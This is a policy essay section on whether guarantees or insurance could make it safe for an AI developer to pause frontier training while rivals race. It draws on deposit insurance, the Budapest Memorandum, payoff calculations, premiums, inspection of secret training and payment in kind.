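Deposit insurance covers depositors, while the bank takes the risks. A guarantee for a developer that holds back alone would cover a company that has already stopped its most dangerous work, so it wouldn't directly reward reckless training. It could still lead the developer to neglect its own defences, for example by trying less hard to keep its customers and researchers or spending less on protecting its models from theft.

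Banks have done something similar. *Deposit insurance adoption and bank risk taking* (2013) found that banks' capital ratios fell by about 15% after countries adopted deposit insurance, leaving them with a thinner cushion against losses. Large banks' ratios did not respond to the insurance.

The form of the guarantor's payment affects whether a developer that holds back alone has an incentive to limit its own losses. Suppose the developer could spend 1 on keeping its customers and so avoid a loss of 2. If the guarantor promises a fixed payment of 5, the developer ends up with 6 if it makes the effort and 5 if it doesn't. If the guarantor instead promises to top the developer up to 5, the effort saves the guarantor money but leaves the developer with 4 rather than 5. A fixed payment preserves the incentive, but it may be too large or too small for the actual loss.

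An insured developer might also do less to stop a rival from racing. In the two-developer game, suppose a restrainer can spend 1 on trying to get its rival to stop, for example by sharing evidence of danger or lobbying for a law, and that this raises the chance that the rival stops by 20 percentage points. Without a guarantee, the restrainer gets 10 if the rival stops and 0 if it races, so the effort is worth 2. With a guarantee just over 4, the effort is still worth about 1.2. With a guarantee of 6, it is worth only 0.8, which is less than it costs, so the restrainer would not make it. With a guarantee above 10, the restrainer would prefer that the rival race.

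A guarantor therefore has good reason to promise little more than it thinks is needed to make restraint the developer's best choice, based on what it knows about the developer's payoffs.

### What did Ukraine receive for giving up nuclear weapons?

A developer also has to believe the guarantor will pay. A promise of 5 makes restraint a dominant strategy in the game only if the developer thinks the chance of payment is above 80%.

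People often cite Ukraine as a country that gave up nuclear weapons in return for a guarantee that then failed. An editor's note in Kyiv Post's *Text of 1994 Budapest Memorandum*, for instance, states that the United States, Britain and Russia "were to guarantee" Ukraine's sovereignty and territory. The official text, the *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine’s accession* (1994), promised much less. Besides agreeing to consult if questions arose, the three powers undertook to:

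- respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders
- refrain from threatening or using force against it, except in self-defence or as the United Nations Charter allows
- refrain from economic coercion
- seek immediate help from the UN Security Council if Ukraine faced aggression, or a threat of it, involving nuclear weapons
- refrain from using nuclear weapons against it, with an exception for attacks that it made alongside a nuclear power

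None of them promised to send troops, weapons or money. Ukraine had asked for guarantees, but according to Euromaidan Press (2014) these would have amounted to an alliance, which none of the three was prepared to join. The wording may have added to the confusion, because the English title refers to "assurances" while the equally valid Russian and Ukrainian versions use the word for "guarantees".

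Russia broke its promises when it seized Crimea in 2014 and again when it invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions and sent weapons, which was more than the memorandum required. Ukraine had a pledge from the country most likely to attack it but no real guarantee from anyone else, so no insurer had refused a valid claim. An appeal to the Security Council would have been of little use, because Russia has a veto there.

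An AI guarantee with similar wording would leave a developer that held back alone in Ukraine's position. The guarantee would need to name a payer, an amount and a deadline, and the payer should not be one of the parties that might race. It would also help if the developer could reverse its decision. Ukraine's last warheads left in 1996, long before Russia attacked. A developer that stops training but keeps its staff, data and chips can start again if the guarantor fails to pay, so it has to trust the guarantor for months rather than decades.

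Doubts about a guarantor can do damage before anyone makes a claim. Kane and Demirguc-Kunt describe how, when a deposit insurance fund in Ohio got into trouble in 1985, depositors pulled their money out of the institutions it insured but left it in others. Two years later, as people realised that the federal insurer of savings and loan associations was insolvent, riskier associations had to pay more interest even on fully insured deposits.

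### Who could insure a frontier developer?

Private insurers offer far too little cover for such a guarantee. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the American think tank CSIS, reports that specialist AI policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, although Semafor notes that sources disagree about the amount. That sum is about 0.07% of what Anthropic alone has committed to spend on chips and servers. These policies cover lawsuits and faulty products, which insurers understand better than the cost of pausing while a rival continues.

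Insurers use nine criteria to judge whether they can insure a risk. According to CSIS, generative AI fails three of them outright: nobody knows how large the losses could be, nobody knows how often they will occur, and the customer knows far more about the risk than the insurer does. A guarantee against a rival racing ahead would have the same three problems.

The claims would also arrive together. Fire insurers rely on few houses burning down in the same year, but one developer that races harms all those that held back. If five developers each had $30 billion of cover and one of them raced, the other four could claim $120 billion at once.

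Some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money to cover legal claims themselves, according to EconoFact. A developer could likewise save enough cash to survive a pause. It would then need less from a guarantor, but its savings wouldn't restore a lead it lost during the pause.

A large government is the most plausible guarantor for companies because it could raise $120 billion. CSIS recommends a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses that private insurers can't absorb, and compares it to the American scheme for nuclear accidents. It warns that the nuclear scheme has a simpler trigger because the locations of reactors are known. A government would also have to convince developers that its successors would honour the promise, and the short life of the AI diffusion rule gives them reason to doubt it.

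The money could be put in an independent account beforehand, so that those covered by the guarantee would have to trust whoever controls the account instead of future governments. This would be expensive. If the money earned three percentage points less there than it could elsewhere, holding $120 billion would cost $3.6 billion a year. It would not work for the United States or China, because no outside body could hold enough to compensate either country for losing a race it sees as a matter of survival.

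### Which losses can't money repair?

A depositor loses money, which an insurer can replace in full. A race to build more capable AI could end in a catastrophe, or give the winner enough power to ignore courts and contracts. The guarantor might then no longer exist, or might be unable to deliver anything useful to the party that held back.

These two outcomes affect the decision to hold back in different ways.

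| If a rival races and... | Is the restrainer worse off for having held back? | Could a guarantor repair the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| it takes the restrainer's customers | Yes | Yes, with enough money |
| it causes a catastrophe | Probably not | No |
| it gains decisive power | Yes | No |

A catastrophe would harm a developer as much if it held back as if it raced, and by racing it might make one more likely. The danger therefore gives a developer a reason to race only if it believes its participation would make the race safer. Many people at the leading companies believe this, and a payout would not change their minds.

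Decisive power is the harder problem, because a party that holds back is more likely to end up at the winner's mercy. Suppose this outcome is worth −50 in the two-developer game, and no payment can reach the loser. Racing against a racer is still worth 4. If *q* is the chance that a lone restrainer ends up in this position, a guarantee of *g* makes restraint better than racing against a racer only when

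(1 − *q*)*g* − 50*q* > 4.

| Chance of ending up at the winner's mercy | Guarantee must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4 |
| 1% | 4.5 |
| 5% | 6.8 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 20% | 17.5 |

At 10%, the guarantor has to pay as much as joint restraint is worth, and at 20% it has to pay far more. Relying on these payments is also a gamble, because the restrainer becomes rich if the rival fails to dominate it but loses everything if the rival succeeds. A company's shareholders might accept that gamble if the probability of domination were low enough, but a government responsible for its citizens' safety probably would not. Katzke and Futerman reached a similar conclusion about states that fear for their survival.

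A guarantor could do more by stepping in when a rival starts a large training run, while it can still help the restrainer, instead of waiting for the run to succeed. It could provide stronger cyber defences or a reserve of chips that lets the restrainer resume training quickly. But using the chips would put the restrainer back in the race. Such a backstop could make a short pause safer to try, but it couldn't keep the pause going once a rival had broken it.

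### What if the restraint is cheap or false?

Many companies don't train frontier models because they can't afford to. If a guarantor paid everyone that held back, it would mostly pay companies that were never going to race. Suppose it promises 5 to each of ten developers, only two of which could reach the frontier. If one of those two races, the guarantor owes 45, and 40 of that goes to the eight that couldn't have raced. Russia's position under the Kyoto Protocol was similar, since its emissions had collapsed before it agreed to limit them.

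Calomiris and Chen describe a related problem in banking. Deposit insurance lets managers who are bad at judging risk keep their jobs, because insured depositors don't worry about their savings and so don't drive them out. A generous guarantee could likewise keep a failing AI developer in business if the developer could present its failure as restraint.

If the guarantor announced in advance that it would cover only developers that had already trained a model above a certain size, companies just below that size would have a reason to train one more large model to qualify. Paying developers according to the training runs they cancelled would encourage them to announce enormous runs they never meant to start. The guarantor could reduce both problems by basing eligibility and payments on spending and contracts from before it announced the scheme, although those records would soon be out of date.

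False restraint is a more serious problem, because a developer can claim to be holding back while it secretly trains a model. If a rival races openly, a developer that does hold back gets its guaranteed 5. One that races in secret could collect that 5 plus the usual 4 from racing, for a total of 9.

Suppose an inspector catches secret racing with probability *d*, and a developer that is caught loses the guarantee but keeps the 4. Honesty pays better when

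*g* > 4 + (1 − *d*)*g*, which simplifies to *d* > 4/*g*.

With a guarantee of 5, the inspector has to catch more than 80% of secret racers to deter cheating. A guarantee of 8 lowers that threshold to 50%, because a cheat has more to lose. The guarantor could instead keep the guarantee at 5 and ask each developer for a deposit of 5. If a cheat lost both, a detection rate above 40% would be enough.

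Insurers may be poor inspectors. CSIS cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who concluded that cyber insurers largely failed to improve their customers' security. The insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked few searching questions, and enforced their requirements inconsistently. Competing guarantors of AI restraint might also win customers by inspecting them less. A single public guarantor would avoid that pressure, but developers could not switch to another if it treated them unfairly.

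### What would the remedies cost?

**Higher premiums** are the usual answer to careless customers. Kgari and colleagues cite evidence that charging riskier banks more can reduce moral hazard, but Kane and Demirguc-Kunt warn that setting the right price is politically and administratively difficult.

In AI, a premium can also cancel out the guarantee. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival will hold back, and the guarantor promises a payout of 3. The expected payout is 1.5, so the premium must also be 1.5 to cover it. The table shows the developer's average payoffs.

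| | Restrain | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee with no premium | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Premium paid only by developers that restrain | 5 | 5.5 |
| Same premium paid by every developer | 5 | 4 |

If only the developers who hold back pay for the guarantee, they will go back to racing to avoid the charge. Charging every developer, including those that race, removes that incentive, so holding back remains the better choice. Most countries make deposit insurance compulsory for banks, and a guarantee for AI restraint would probably need a compulsory levy too. Imposing the levy would require a government with power over every important developer, and small companies would object to paying for a race between the large ones.

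**Partial cover** leaves the developer with some of the loss, so it still has a reason to protect itself and to discourage its rival from racing, but some of the fear also remains. The World Economic Forum's *Can deposit insurance prevent a new banking crisis?* (2014) judged that insurance had largely prevented open runs in the financial crisis, with the British bank Northern Rock as an exception. Britain then fully insured only the first £2,000 of a person's deposits and 90% of the next £33,000, and customers queued in the street to withdraw their savings. In the two-developer game, cutting a guarantee from just over 4 to 3 raises the critical belief from zero to 25%. That may be acceptable if the developers already trust each other somewhat, but not if they expect the worst.

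**Inspection** helps with false claims and lets the guarantor promise more with less risk. But a developer that asks for protection must open its own laboratories to inspectors, as must its rival. The guarantor also has to decide how to handle unclear evidence. If it pays too readily, cheats will profit, but if it demands near certainty, an honest restrainer could wait months for its money and lose its researchers in the meantime.

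**Payment in kind** can make it less profitable for companies to claim for restraint that costs them little, if the guarantor chooses the right kind. Access to a leading model would attract laggards, since they would gain the most from it. Paying a restrainer's researchers to work on safety would attract laggards less, because a company without a research team would have little to claim for. It would also keep the team together in case the developer needed to resume development. But it wouldn't replace shareholders' lost profits, and inspectors would have to check that the researchers weren't improving the next model.

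Paying out a guarantee in cash could help fund the AI race. Schwarcz and Wolff found that cyber insurers routinely reimbursed ransoms, which arguably helped finance the criminals. Similarly, a developer that held back alone might keep its customers by spending its payout on renting the model of a rival that kept racing.
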